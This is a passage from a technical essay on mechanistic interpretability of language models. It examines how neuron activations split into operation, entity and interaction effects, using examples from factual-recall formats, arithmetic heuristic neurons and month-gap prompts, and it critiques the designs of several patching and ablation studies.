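A mask can also be specific to a cell without containing a single neuron that is. Suppose the model answers correctly when its total support for the answer is at least 5, and that neurons for the fact and neurons for the format contribute 4 each. Now zero half of the France neurons and half of the open-question neurons:

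| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| **France** | 2 + 2 = 4 (wrong) | 2 + 4 = 6 (right) |
| **Japan** | 4 + 2 = 6 (right) | 4 + 4 = 8 (right) |

Only one cell fails, even though every neuron in the mask is like P or Q. Elhelo and colleagues argue that damage to a shared store would affect the fact in every format, and that damage to a format's circuitry would affect every fact in that format. This holds for a mask that removes enough of either, but not for one that removes a little of both. The model plausibly has more support for each answer than it needs, because they kept only facts that it recalled well in all formats.

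Their sufficiency test replaces France with a placeholder, which makes the support in the example 0 + 4, and the model fails in both formats. Restoring half of the France neurons raises the support to 2 + 4 in both formats, so under a simple additive account the answer should return in both. In the experiments, it mostly returned only in the format used to train the mask. This counts against the additive account and makes the restoration results better evidence for format-specific units than the ablation results.

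Formats also require different answers: "Paris" for an open question, a number for multiple choice, and "True" for a correct statement. A neuron that promotes "Paris" would therefore matter for some formats and not others. Open questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts share both the subject and the answer, so they make a cleaner comparison. The masks for these two formats were also largely separate, but this pair produced the one clear exception in Gemma-2-27B. For official languages, restoring the fill-in-the-blank mask recovered 45% of the loss on open questions.

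Most of these masks could include both neurons and attention heads. In Gemma-2-9B, the masks trained without the ban on sharing contained no heads, so their effects come from MLP neurons alone. These are still the effects of sets of neurons. To find out whether individual neurons respond to one cell, one row or one column, the researchers could record them over the whole table.

Both findings could be true of the same model. The same units might serve questions about France's capital and its currency, while recalling the capital depends on partly different units in an open question and in a multiple-choice one. But we can't work out from the two studies what proportion of units fits each pattern, since each study selected its units with a rule that favours one outcome. Measuring the proportions requires estimating the two main effects and the interaction for every neuron, without selecting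 for either outcome.

### Correcting each neuron's shares for noise

The decomposition from the beginning treats the activation in each cell as exact. In practice it is a mean over a few wordings, which has some error. Let v be the variance of that error, and assume for now that the errors in different cells are independent. In a table of three operations and ten entities, the noise divides up in proportion to the number of independent values in each part:

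| Part | Independent values | Noise added to its mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1 | 1/30 of v |
| Operation effect | 2 | 2/30 of v |
| Entity effect | 9 | 9/30 of v |
| Interaction | 18 | 18/30 of v |

With ten entities, noise adds nine times as much variance to the interaction as to the operation effect. In general, the ratio is the number of entities minus one. Each operation effect is an average over all ten entities, so most of the errors cancel, whereas the interaction is calculated from what is left over in each cell. A neuron that responds to neither factor would appear to have 62% of its variance in the interaction, 31% in the entity effect and 7% in the operation effect. A researcher who doesn't correct for this noise could easily conclude that most neurons are pair-specific.

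To correct for this, one takes the variance between wordings within each cell, divides it by the number of wordings, and averages over the cells. That is an estimate of v. Then one subtracts each part's portion. For a neuron with v = 0.5, the calculation might look like this:

| | Operation | Entity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mean square | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Expected from noise | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
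| Corrected | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Share before correction | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Share after correction | 53% | 19% | 28% |

For some neurons, a corrected value will be slightly negative. It is better to keep these values when averaging over neurons, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards.

Zhao and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to their emotion neurons. Their measure of activity is the proportion P of tokens at which the output of the neuron's gate is positive. A proportion over T tokens has a variance of about P(1 − P)/T, so they could calculate v without replicates. With b for the emotion effect, and eight languages and five emotions, their estimates are

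interaction variance = (mean of γ²) / f − v, where f = 7/8 × 4/5

emotion variance = (mean of b²) / g − v/8, where g = 4/5

Dividing by f and g corrects for the requirement that the fitted effects sum to zero, which makes them a little too small. In the formulas, the interaction loses all of v, while the emotion effect loses only an eighth of it.

In their data, noise made up 13% to 22% of the raw interaction, and correcting for it changed the shares by no more than 0.03. These neurons were highly emotion-selective and had a strong signal, so the correction would probably matter much more for an ordinary neuron.

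Two features of the calculation could still bias the shares, in opposite directions. The formula for v treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens in a speech clip are likely to resemble each other, so the true noise may be larger, and the interaction smaller, than estimated. The researchers also selected and measured the neurons on the same data. A neuron whose emotion effect happened to come out too high was more likely to be selected, which would exaggerate the part of the response that is constant across languages. Selecting neurons on half of the clips and measuring them on the other half would avoid the second bias.

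Splitting the data can also replace the noise formula. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) carried out the decomposition separately on two halves of their data and multiplied the two estimates of each effect. Real effects remain because they are the same in both halves, while errors are independent, so their products average out to zero. They applied this method to whole layer vectors, with words and grammatical classes as the two factors, and repeated the split 200 times to get an interval for each share. The method could also be used on a single neuron.

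They also tested the method on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on artificial languages whose structure they controlled. In some of these languages, word and class combined purely additively. ReLU networks still developed an interaction, which linear networks can't do. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, but the interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, when 5% would be expected by chance. Noise correction can't remove an interaction that comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity, so with enough data a test for *any* interaction will flag a great many neurons, which makes the size of the share more useful than its significance.

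When the stimuli are prompts, the two halves of the data should use different wordings. The same wording normally serves every country, so a quirk of one "capital" template shifts all ten capital cells together, which violates the assumption of independent errors. Averaging over countries doesn't remove the quirk, so it ends up in the operation effect, where the formula allows for very little noise. If each half uses a different half of the wordings for all countries, the quirks are independent between halves and cancel like any other error.

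The available evidence on the size of interactions, corrected or uncorrected, covers only whole layer states. Houghton and colleagues found an interaction between word and class in all six pretrained models they tested, and it grew from layer to layer. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports that, in three models, the interaction share for prompts that require binding (keeping track of which property belongs to which entity) rose from 9–22% in shallow layers to 49–82% at middle depth. For syntax, it stayed below 10% at every depth sampled. If single neurons follow the same pattern, an interaction share of 40% in a neuron in the middle of the network would be unremarkable for binding prompts but very unusual for syntax prompts, so the natural comparison is with other neurons in the same layer on the same prompts.

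## Arithmetic operators crossed with operands

Arithmetic comes closer to a complete crossed design than factual questions do, because any operator can go with almost any pair of numbers, whereas only people have mothers and only stars have constellations. The operator serves as the operation, and the two numbers, called operands, serve as the entities. The prompt "226 − 68 =" has four tokens in Llama 3 8B, which encodes every whole number up to 1,000 as one token. Changing the operator or a number within that range therefore leaves the prompt's length unchanged, so the experimenter can always record neuron activations at the fourth token, "=".

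Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this format with operands from 0 to 300 and all four basic operators. Not every operand pair appears with every operator, because they dropped prompts whose answer isn't a single token. This removes subtractions with negative answers (about half of the 90,601 operand pairs) and multiplications with large answers (about 94%). Only about 2,600 pairs work with all four operators, and in these the second operand is never above 31. They also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

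### A bag of heuristics

To find the neurons that matter for an answer, Nikankin and colleagues patched one neuron at a time at the "=" token. For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38. They averaged this effect over prompts and ranked the neurons separately for each operator. They patched the product of a gated neuron's two readings, so their units are neurons in the strict sense.

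Few neurons had a large effect. In the second half of Llama 3 8B's layers, the researchers kept about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), replaced the rest with their mean activations, and preserved most of the model's arithmetic. They measured success by the score of the right answer relative to that of the highest-scoring token. This measure is a little more lenient than accuracy because it can be close to 1 even if the right answer comes second.

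For each important neuron, they drew a heatmap for each operator, with one operand along each axis and the neuron's activation as the colour. Many heatmaps showed simple patterns, which the researchers call heuristics:

| Heuristic | The neuron is active when |
|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the answer lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5 |
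| Digit pattern | an operand or the answer has certain digits in certain places |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal |
| Several answers (division only) | the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers |

On this account, the model has no single procedure for subtraction. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer. An automatic method assigned at least one heuristic to 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator. The researchers zeroed all the neurons with a given heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on prompts that didn't.

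The procedure can misclassify neurons when it matches them to heuristics about the answer, because it first multiplies each neuron's activation by how strongly its output vector promotes the right answer. A neuron whose output vector promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 would count as a range neuron for answers even if it were equally active on every prompt. The raw heatmaps are better evidence. They show, for example, that one neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports that the most important neurons for "3+5=" all promote "8" or "eight", but this finding also concerns their output vectors and doesn't show what activates them.

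Nikankin and colleagues also report that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it. This figure comes from the average overlap between two operators' lists, which is 54% when the number of shared neurons is divided by the number that appear on at least one of the two lists. Two lists of 3,200 neurons with that overlap share about 2,240, or 70% of each list. So on average, only about 30% of one operator's neurons are missing from another operator's list, and the share unique to that operator can't be higher, because those neurons must be missing from all three other lists. Two random lists would share only about 1.5% of their neurons.

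Comparing the heatmaps of a neuron on both lists would show whether it behaves differently under the two operators. A neuron that tracks the first operand has a stripe in the same place in both heatmaps. A neuron that tracks the answer has a diagonal stripe that slopes in opposite directions for addition and subtraction, since a + b is constant along one diagonal and a − b along the other. An operator neuron would be active throughout one heatmap and inactive throughout the other. Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons separately for each operator, so their labels don't include this comparison.

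### The choice of comparison prompt

The prompts "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" have different operators, operands and answers. Patching between them can therefore single out a neuron that tracks any of the three. More selective comparisons are possible. Take one neuron that is active on every subtraction, one that is active when the first operand is between 200 and 250, and one that is active when the answer is between 150 and 180. All three are active on "226 − 68 =", and the table shows which of them change when the experimenter switches to another prompt:

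| Comparison prompt | What differs | Subtraction neuron | First-operand neuron | Answer neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 17 = 38 | operator, operands, answer | changes | changes | changes |
| 226 + 68 = 294 | operator, answer | changes | same | changes |
| 121 − 17 = 104 | operands, answer | same | changes | changes |
| 90 + 68 = 158 | operator, first operand | changes | changes | same |
| 175 − 17 = 158 | operands | same | changes | same |

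No prompt in the table changes the subtraction neuron alone. Swapping only the operator almost always changes the answer too, so keeping the answer requires a different operand. The exceptions are few because a + b equals a − b only if b is 0, and cases such as 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 rarely occur. But the prompts can be used in combination, since of the three neurons, only the subtraction neuron changes on both 226 + 68 and 90 + 68 and stays the same on 175 − 17.

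Patching from "90 + 68 =" into "226 − 68 =" leaves the correct answer at 158, so it helps to check for the answers that mixing the two prompts would produce. The model should move towards 226 + 68 = 294 if patching transfers only the operator, and towards 90 − 68 = 22 if it transfers only the first operand. Patching an answer neuron should cause neither shift.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already used more selective comparisons than Nikankin and colleagues' random one, though on whole MLP blocks. They patched the output of each block in GPT-J, an older open model, and calculated how much of the total effect came from the later half of the layers at the last token:

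| Swap | Example | Share from late blocks at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Operands, with a new answer | 11 + 7 and 20 + 9 | 40.2% |
| Operator only | the sum and the product of 11 and 7 | 31.4% |
| Operands, with the same answer | 25 + 7 and 14 + 18 | 4.4% |

The late blocks mattered much less when the answer stayed the same, which suggests that they mostly carry information about the answer. Their effect also dropped in three other models, to between 6% and 8%. The attention layers, by contrast, had similar effects whether or not the answer changed, as expected if they carry the operands.

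The size of the drop partly reflects the formula. With different answers r and r′, the effect is half the sum of two relative changes, one in the probability of each answer. If both answers are the same and patching multiplies the probability by x, the formula reduces to

effect = ½ (x + 1/x) − 1

For x = 1.1, the same-answer effect is about 0.005. With different answers, raising one probability by a factor of 1.1 and lowering the other by the same factor gives 0.1, about 22 times as much. For x = 10, the different-answer effect is only about twice as large. The same-answer comparison shrinks small effects more than large ones, which could lower the late blocks' share. Stolfo and colleagues also measured changes in log-probability, which don't have this problem, and reached the same conclusions, so the formula is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

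The operator-only result is harder to interpret. The sum of 11 and 7 is 18 and their product is 77, so the 31.4% could come from the operator or the answer. Stolfo and colleagues kept the operator fixed in their same-answer swap. The most helpful comparison here would change the operator while keeping the answer, as in 226 − 68 and 90 + 68, but they didn't run it.

### Answer neurons look like interactions

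A crossed table of operators and operands shows why answer neurons are a problem for the decomposition into main effects and an interaction. Consider a neuron with an activation of 4 when the answer is 158 and 0 otherwise:

| | 226 and 68 | 90 and 68 |
|---|---|---|
| **Add** | 0 (answer 294) | 4 (answer 158) |
| **Subtract** | 4 (answer 158) | 0 (answer 22) |

Both rows and both columns average 2, so the neuron has no operator effect or operand effect, and the interaction accounts for all of its variance. The neuron responds only to the answer, but a researcher who stopped there would conclude that it responds to particular pairings of operator and operands. For a neuron active only on 226 − 68, the variance would be divided equally among the operator effect, the operand effect and the interaction, as it is for neuron R in the table of capitals and currencies.

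Unlike the table of capitals, arithmetic can separate a response to the answer from a response to the pairing of operator and operands. With operands from 0 to 300, 159 additions and 143 subtractions give 158. If the neuron responds similarly to all of them, the answer explains its interaction. Only four multiplications and one division give 158, so those operators provide a much weaker test.

It might seem natural to make the answer a third factor and cross it with the other two. This is impossible, because the operator and operands already determine the answer. The experimenter can match some of the factors, but then the others become unbalanced:

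- If additions and subtractions have the same operands, the sums are at least as large as the differences. A neuron that responds to large answers then looks like an addition neuron.
- If they have the same answer, the operands differ. Every addition that gives 158 has a first operand of at most 158, and every subtraction that gives 158 has one of at least 158. A neuron that responds to large first operands then looks like a subtraction neuron.

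Each set of prompts rules out the mistake that the other allows, so an operator label is much more convincing if the neuron prefers the same operator in both sets.

### Symbols, word problems and code

A neuron that passes both tests could still be responding to the sign "−" rather than to subtraction. Researchers can separate the two by expressing the operation in more than one way, as the monkey experiments did with two cues for each rule. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Python uses the usual signs for addition and subtraction, so the word problems are the stricter test.

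For each operator and format, they used patching to rank MLP neurons at the last token, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done. They then took the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. The relative overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined for longer lists, so the neurons with the largest effects were the most consistently shared. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the shared set used to study heuristics had 784 neurons. If the lists contained 200 neurons per layer, as in the final ranking, three random lists would share less than one neuron on average across all 16 layers.

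These 784 neurons would be about a quarter of a 3,200-neuron list, whereas the lists for two operators in Nikankin and colleagues' study shared 70% of their neurons. The comparison is rough, because a neuron is less likely to appear on three lists than on two, and the ranking methods differ. Still, it gives no reason to think that the important neurons depend more on the operation than on the format.

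Naganna and colleagues first kept the shared neurons and replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with their means. For addition and subtraction, the score of the right answer came close to its normal level when the shared set was drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. They then removed only the shared neurons, which quickly lowered the score, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect. The first test left the attention layers and the first 16 layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only when the rest of the model has already identified the numbers and the operation in the problem.

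The third experiment concerned problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. Such cases are common. Llama 3 8B got 97% of the multiplications right as code, but 75% in symbols and 65% as word problems. The researchers recorded the shared neurons' activations on the successful version and inserted them at the last token of the failed version:

| Operator | Failures corrected by activations from the same problem in another format |
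|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% |
| Division | about 90% from word problems, less consistent from code |

The targets in this table are symbolic prompts. Patching the same number of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because each format has its own neurons for arithmetic.

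The neurons might instead correct the failure merely by supplying the answer, since the successful version has the same operator, operands and answer as the failed one. The original mistake could then lie in earlier parts of the model that differ between formats. A mismatched control would help to distinguish these cases. Suppose the failed prompt is "226 − 68 =" and the activations come from a successful subtraction of other numbers, with the answer 40. The neurons carry the answer if the model now answers 40, but something more general, such as the operation, if it answers 158. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched operands but discuss only the matched and random results. Activations from a prompt with the same answer and a different operator, such as 90 + 68 written as code, would provide another test. If they corrected "226 − 68 =" just as well, the operator would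 be irrelevant to what the neurons transfer.

Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons by heuristic, using Nikankin and colleagues' procedure, which can give a neuron several labels. For addition in Llama 3 8B, between 75% and 81% of the labels concerned the answer, depending on the format. In the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, the proportion was 44% to 64%.

The researchers also found that the labels agreed across formats far more than chance predicts, although only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the labels for answers depend partly on a neuron's output vector, which is the same in every format. The test for chance agreement shuffled the labels among neurons, which would not remove this effect. Repeating the classification using only activations would remove it.

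The study makes it unlikely that the shared neurons only detect an operator sign, but it doesn't show that they are selective for the operation. A neuron that is active whenever the answer is between 150 and 180 would also be important in all three formats. To show operation selectivity, a neuron would have to respond more to subtraction than to addition in each format, both in prompts with matched operands and in prompts with matched answers.

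Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied additions that have no plus sign and in which one operand is not a number word, such as "What month is six months after August?" They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that are involved in these questions, in similar questions about weekdays and hours, and in ordinary sums. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recovered many of the same neurons with a gradient-based ranking that takes less compute, including 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition and 14 of 15 for weekdays.

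The activations of these neurons vary periodically with the sum, for example with periods of 2, 5 or 10. If the question is which month comes six months after August, the relevant sum is 8 + 6 = 14, even though the model's answer is "February". Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model computes this sum by patching part of the layer's state, not single neurons, from questions about months into ordinary additions. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. "Answer-tuned" can therefore mean tuned to an intermediate result, which may be missed by checking only the model's final answer. But all four tasks require addition, so they can't show whether the neurons would respond in the same way to 20 − 6.

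### Digits in place of whole numbers

The heatmaps are based on the assumption that the relevant entities are whole numbers. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models calculate digit by digit, with separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units, even when a number such as 347 is a single token. They recorded MLP neuron activity on 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, analysed each operator separately, and avoided problems that require carrying.

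For the units group, they sorted the prompts by the last digits of the two operands, so 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same class because both require 7 + 1. They then calculated each neuron's Fisher score, F, which is the variance between the class averages divided by the variance within classes. The digit pair explains F / (1 + F) of a neuron's total variance. The thresholds that worked best for addition in Llama 3 8B were between 0.5 and 0.9, so the digit pair had to explain at least 33% to 47% of the variance. A neuron that doesn't respond to anything in the prompts would score about 0.06 for the units by chance.

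To test the groups, the researchers patched them from one addition to another. If they patch the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model should answer 573, with only the last digit changed. In their main experiment, the two additions shared one operand, and the results for Llama 3 8B were as follows:

| Group patched | Increase in the probability of the expected mixed answer | Model switched to that answer |
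|---|---|---|
| Units | 31 points | 51% |
| Tens | 23 points | 33% |
| Hundreds | 46 points | 68.5% |

Other mixtures of digits mostly gained much less, so the groups are fairly specific. The rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best threshold for each group. Together, the groups include about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed, so many of the neurons in these groups may contribute little.

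Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics are fragments of these digit groups. For example, a neuron for answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 follows a rule about the units digit, because those answers end in 4 or 9. A neuron for answers from 900 to 999 responds to a 9 in the hundreds place. The researchers drew heatmaps over digits for some of the highest-scoring neurons and found a neuron for even answers in the units group and one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The check was small and qualitative, but it shows that the two accounts can describe the same neuron.

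Digits probably can't explain all the heuristics. The remainder after division by 3 or 7 depends on every digit of a number. Nikankin and colleagues dropped some divisors from their list because no neuron matched them but kept 3 and 7, so at least a few neurons apparently fit rules based on these remainders. A neuron that responds to a range such as 150 to 180 also requires a combination of the hundreds and tens digits, which would be an interaction between digit positions in the digit account.

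The two studies also disagree about how far addition and subtraction share neurons. Baeumel and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons per layer for each operator and found an average overlap of 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. They conclude that the two operators mostly use different neurons. But for the tens in layer 15, their lists of the top 1,000 neurons share only two neurons (0.2%), the same number as their lists of the top 50, when chance alone would produce about 70. The longer lists may have contained far fewer neurons than their stated length, which would make the percentages too low. The 70% overlap in Nikankin and colleagues' study is also hard to compare with these figures, because it concerns neurons that affect the answer, while the Fisher scores behind Baeumel and colleagues' figures measure only how neurons' activations vary.

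Digits matter for entity labels too. If a neuron responds to 226 − 68 but not to 226 − 17, it may track the number 68 or only its last digit. Testing 38 and 61 as the second operand would help show which. The Fisher score can't distinguish a neuron for the operand digits 7 and 1 from one for the answer digit 8, because within a single operator the digit pair fixes the answer digit. Same-answer comparisons help here too, because a neuron for the answer digit should respond alike to 7 + 1, 5 + 3 and 9 − 1 in the units place, while a neuron for the operand digits should respond differently to them.

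## An operation that no single word names

In nearly all the experiments so far, the prompt contains a word or sign for the operation, so a neuron that detects that word or sign can be mistaken for an operation neuron. The month prompts of Arora, Liu and colleagues avoid this because no token in them names the operation. In the earlier conference example, the months are January, March and May, and the model has to apply the gap between the first two to the third to get July. If the three months in order are A, B and C, the gap B − A is the operation and C is the entity.

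Twelve pairs of months have a gap of two, from January and March to December and February, so the prompts express this operation in twelve ways. Each month appears once as the first month and once as the second. The same is true for every other gap, so a neuron that responds to "March" as the second month has the same average response to all twelve operations.

### 1,728 combinations of months

The researchers varied the three months independently, which gives 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 prompts. They ran the set ten times, each time with a different combination of a person's name, a noun such as "meeting" or "summit", and a day of the month. All the combinations have the same number of tokens, so the months always fall at the same positions. These replicates vary the prompts less than real paraphrases would, because the sentence structure never changes.

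At the last token, after every layer, the researchers split the residual-stream state into eight terms:

state(A, B, C) = m + h(A) + h(B) + h(C) + h(A, B) + h(B, C) + h(C, A) + h(A, B, C)

This extends the two-factor formula, with one main effect for each month. The A×B term, h(A, B), is the average state over all twelve values of C, minus m, h(A) and h(B). The three-way term, h(A, B, C), is the state minus all the other terms.

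To see where the gap and the answer can appear, consider two imaginary neurons. The gap neuron has an activation of 1 if B is two months after A, and 0 otherwise. The July neuron has an activation of 1 if the right answer is July, and 0 otherwise. Both are active on the prompt with January, March and May. The table gives their average activations over all the prompts that share certain months with it:

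| Months held fixed | Gap neuron | July neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Any one of the three | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| B = March, C = May | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| A = January, C = May | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| A = January, B = March | 1 | 1/12 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

If A is January, all twelve gaps are still equally likely, so the gap neuron has no main effects. Its average differs from 1/12 only when both A and B are fixed, and its A×B term is 1 − 1/12 = 11/12. Fixing C as well changes nothing, so the three-way term is 0. For the July neuron, fixing A as January and B as March still leaves all twelve answers equally likely, and the 11/12 difference appears only in the three-way term. The same reasoning applies to any response that depends only on the gap or only on the answer.

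The A×B term can also include other effects, such as a response to one particular pair of months. Arora, Liu and colleagues therefore measured the fraction of the term's variance that remains after averaging over all pairs with the same gap. This fraction is 1 if the term depends only on the gap. For a random term it is about 0.09, because the term has 121 independent values (11 × 11) and a function of the gap has 11. For the three-way term, grouped by answer instead of gap, the fraction expected by chance is about 0.008 (11/1,331).

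If prompts that repeat a month are included, a detector of repeated words would get a perfect score for following the gap, because A and B are the same word exactly when the gap is zero. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the A×B vectors for a gap of zero were longer than those for any other gap. The researchers used all the prompts to calculate the terms but excluded those with repeated months from the main results.

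### From the gap to the answer

Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first on 62% of the prompts with three different months, and in its top three on 85%. Three months picked at random would include the right one 25% of the time. The researchers mainly used top-three accuracy, because first-choice accuracy depended more on the size of the gap.

The A×B term already followed the gap closely in the middle layers, and its share of the variance peaked at layer 15. The three-way term had almost no relation to the answer until around layers 17 and 18, where it suddenly began to follow the answer and grew much larger. The interventions showed a change at about the same depth:

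| Change to the state at the last token | Layers 15 to 17 | From layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the A×B term | largest drop in accuracy | smaller effect |
| Subtract the three-way term | little effect | sharp drop |
| Subtract the B×C or C×A term | little effect | little effect |
| Keep only the mean and the A×B term | accuracy near normal until about layer 17 | sharp drop |
| Keep only the mean and the three-way term | no better than the mean alone | better than the unmodified model |

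The model can answer even when the state contains only the mean and the A×B term, which carry no information about C. The intervention affects only the last token, so later attention layers can still bring in C from its own position. Feucht and colleagues found a similar order in the same model with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Information about the number of months reached the last token by layer 15, and the starting month seems to have followed at about layer 18.

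The last row's improvement over the unmodified model was unexpected. Arora, Liu and colleagues suggest that the other interactions may interfere with the calculation in the last few layers.

They also tested whether the three-way term depends on the earlier A×B term by subtracting the A×B term at layer 15, running the remaining layers, and decomposing the later states again. The three-way term no longer grew at layer 18. In later layers it recovered a little of its relation to the answer but stayed much smaller than normal.

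The A×B term also mattered before the three-way term in six other models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The same order appeared with weekdays and musical notes in all seven models, and with hours in the two Llama models. In the Gemma models, the change was spread over several layers.

### Orderly terms that the model hardly uses

The B×C and C×A terms also followed their gaps, although the model hardly used them. Control prompts help explain why. One keeps the first sentence but asks which month comes after C, so A and B are irrelevant. Another lists three talks and asks for the date of the second. In these prompts, the pairwise terms could still follow the gaps, although they made up only a small part of the variance. The three-way term stayed close to zero. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*,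 point out that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. A model that has learned these frequencies could therefore have states that follow the gap without calculating it for the task.

The terms differ in size, which weakens the comparison between them. In layer 15, for one of the ten replicates, the A×B vectors had an average length of about 3.3 over the non-zero gaps, against 1.2 for B×C and 1.7 for C×A. Subtracting the A×B term therefore changes the state two to three times as much as subtracting either of the others, which could account for some of the difference in damage. Subtracting random vectors with the length of the A×B term would show how much.

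Two further experiments make it unlikely that size is the main reason. In the first, the researchers replaced the average A×B vector for one gap with the average vector for another. This raised the score of the month the new gap would lead to, most effectively in layers 15 to 17. A large but meaningless disturbance would not raise that month's score in particular.

The second experiment replaced the A×B term in the month prompts with the A×B term from prompts about hours, such as the time between 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock. This restored the accuracy lost by subtracting the original term. The hour prompts have no months in them, so the restored information can't be about particular months. Transfer from months to hours worked less well.

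These are whole residual-stream states, which can vary with the gap even if no single neuron does. For example, twelve neurons could each respond to a different one of the twelve month pairs with a gap of two, and all have the same output vector. Their summed output would indicate a gap of two for all twelve pairs, although each neuron responds to only one.

### Addition neurons with a stated number of months

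The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 are the closest available evidence about single neurons. The researchers first found a few directions in the layer's output that carry the sum in ordinary addition. Replacing a state's values along these directions with those from another prompt makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The researchers then selected the neurons whose output vectors lie largely along these directions. Because they did not consider what activates the neurons when selecting them, the neurons' activation patterns are independent evidence.

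The 28 neurons are about 0.2% of the layer, but they do most of its work on these questions:

| Task | Unmodified accuracy | With the 28 neurons set to zero | With all other neurons in layer 18 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

Zeroing them also reduced accuracy on two other wordings of each calendar question, although the model already did poorly on some of these. Before zeroing, it got only 19% right when asked which month a pregnant woman would give birth in.

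Feucht and colleagues used a fully crossed design, recording each neuron on every combination of starting point and number of steps. They also recorded the two readings that a gated neuron multiplies. One neuron's gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other reading is active when the number of steps leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The gate thus depends on the entity and the other reading on the operation, as in the product g(o)·h(e) introduced at the beginning. They classify 17 of the 28 neurons as "split" for the hour questions, meaning that each reading clearly favours one input, though both may favour the same one. In ordinary addition, both readings of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers.

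Another neuron responds only if the starting point and the number of steps are both even. It follows the same pattern as neuron R in the first example, with even and odd in place of the two countries and the two questions.

Entity labels can be misleading for these neurons. One neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to seven months after June, seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. The hour prompts indicate that the neuron follows the last digit of a number, though it would seem to respond to June if tested only on month prompts.

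These questions state the number of steps in a word such as "six", so neurons that respond to them may only be responding to that word. Feucht and colleagues did not study questions that ask for the distance between two months, the step that produces the gap in the other task. It is therefore unknown whether any of the 28 neurons helps to compute the gap.

### The month experiment on single neurons

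A neuron-level version would record every MLP neuron at the last token on all 1,728 combinations and divide each neuron's variance among the seven terms after the mean. Some simple responses would give these results:

| Neuron responds to | Share of variance | Part of the largest term that follows the gap or answer |
|---|---|---|
| March as the second month | B 100% | not applicable |
| A gap of two months | A×B 100% | 100% (gap) |
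| January followed by March | A×B 85%, A and B 8% each | 9% (gap) |
| The answer July | three-way 100% | 100% (answer) |
| A gap of two months starting from May | three-way 85%, A×B and C 8% each | 9% (answer) |

As the last two rows show, the design can distinguish a response to the answer from a response to one pairing of operation and entity. This is possible because, as in arithmetic, different pairings can give the same answer. Twelve combinations of gap and starting month lead to July.

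Correcting for noise would be essential. The three-way term has 1,331 of the 1,727 independent values, so a neuron that responds to nothing in the prompts would appear to have 77% of its variance in that term. The ten replicates provide a noise estimate.

Neurons that follow the gap would then need a causal test. An experimenter could patch their activations from a prompt with January and April into the prompt with January, March and May. If the neurons carry the gap, the answer should change from July to August. Patching from a prompt with February and April should leave the answer at July, because the gap is still two months. Neurons that follow the gap between B and C would make a better comparison group than random neurons, because they respond just as systematically but should affect the answer much less.

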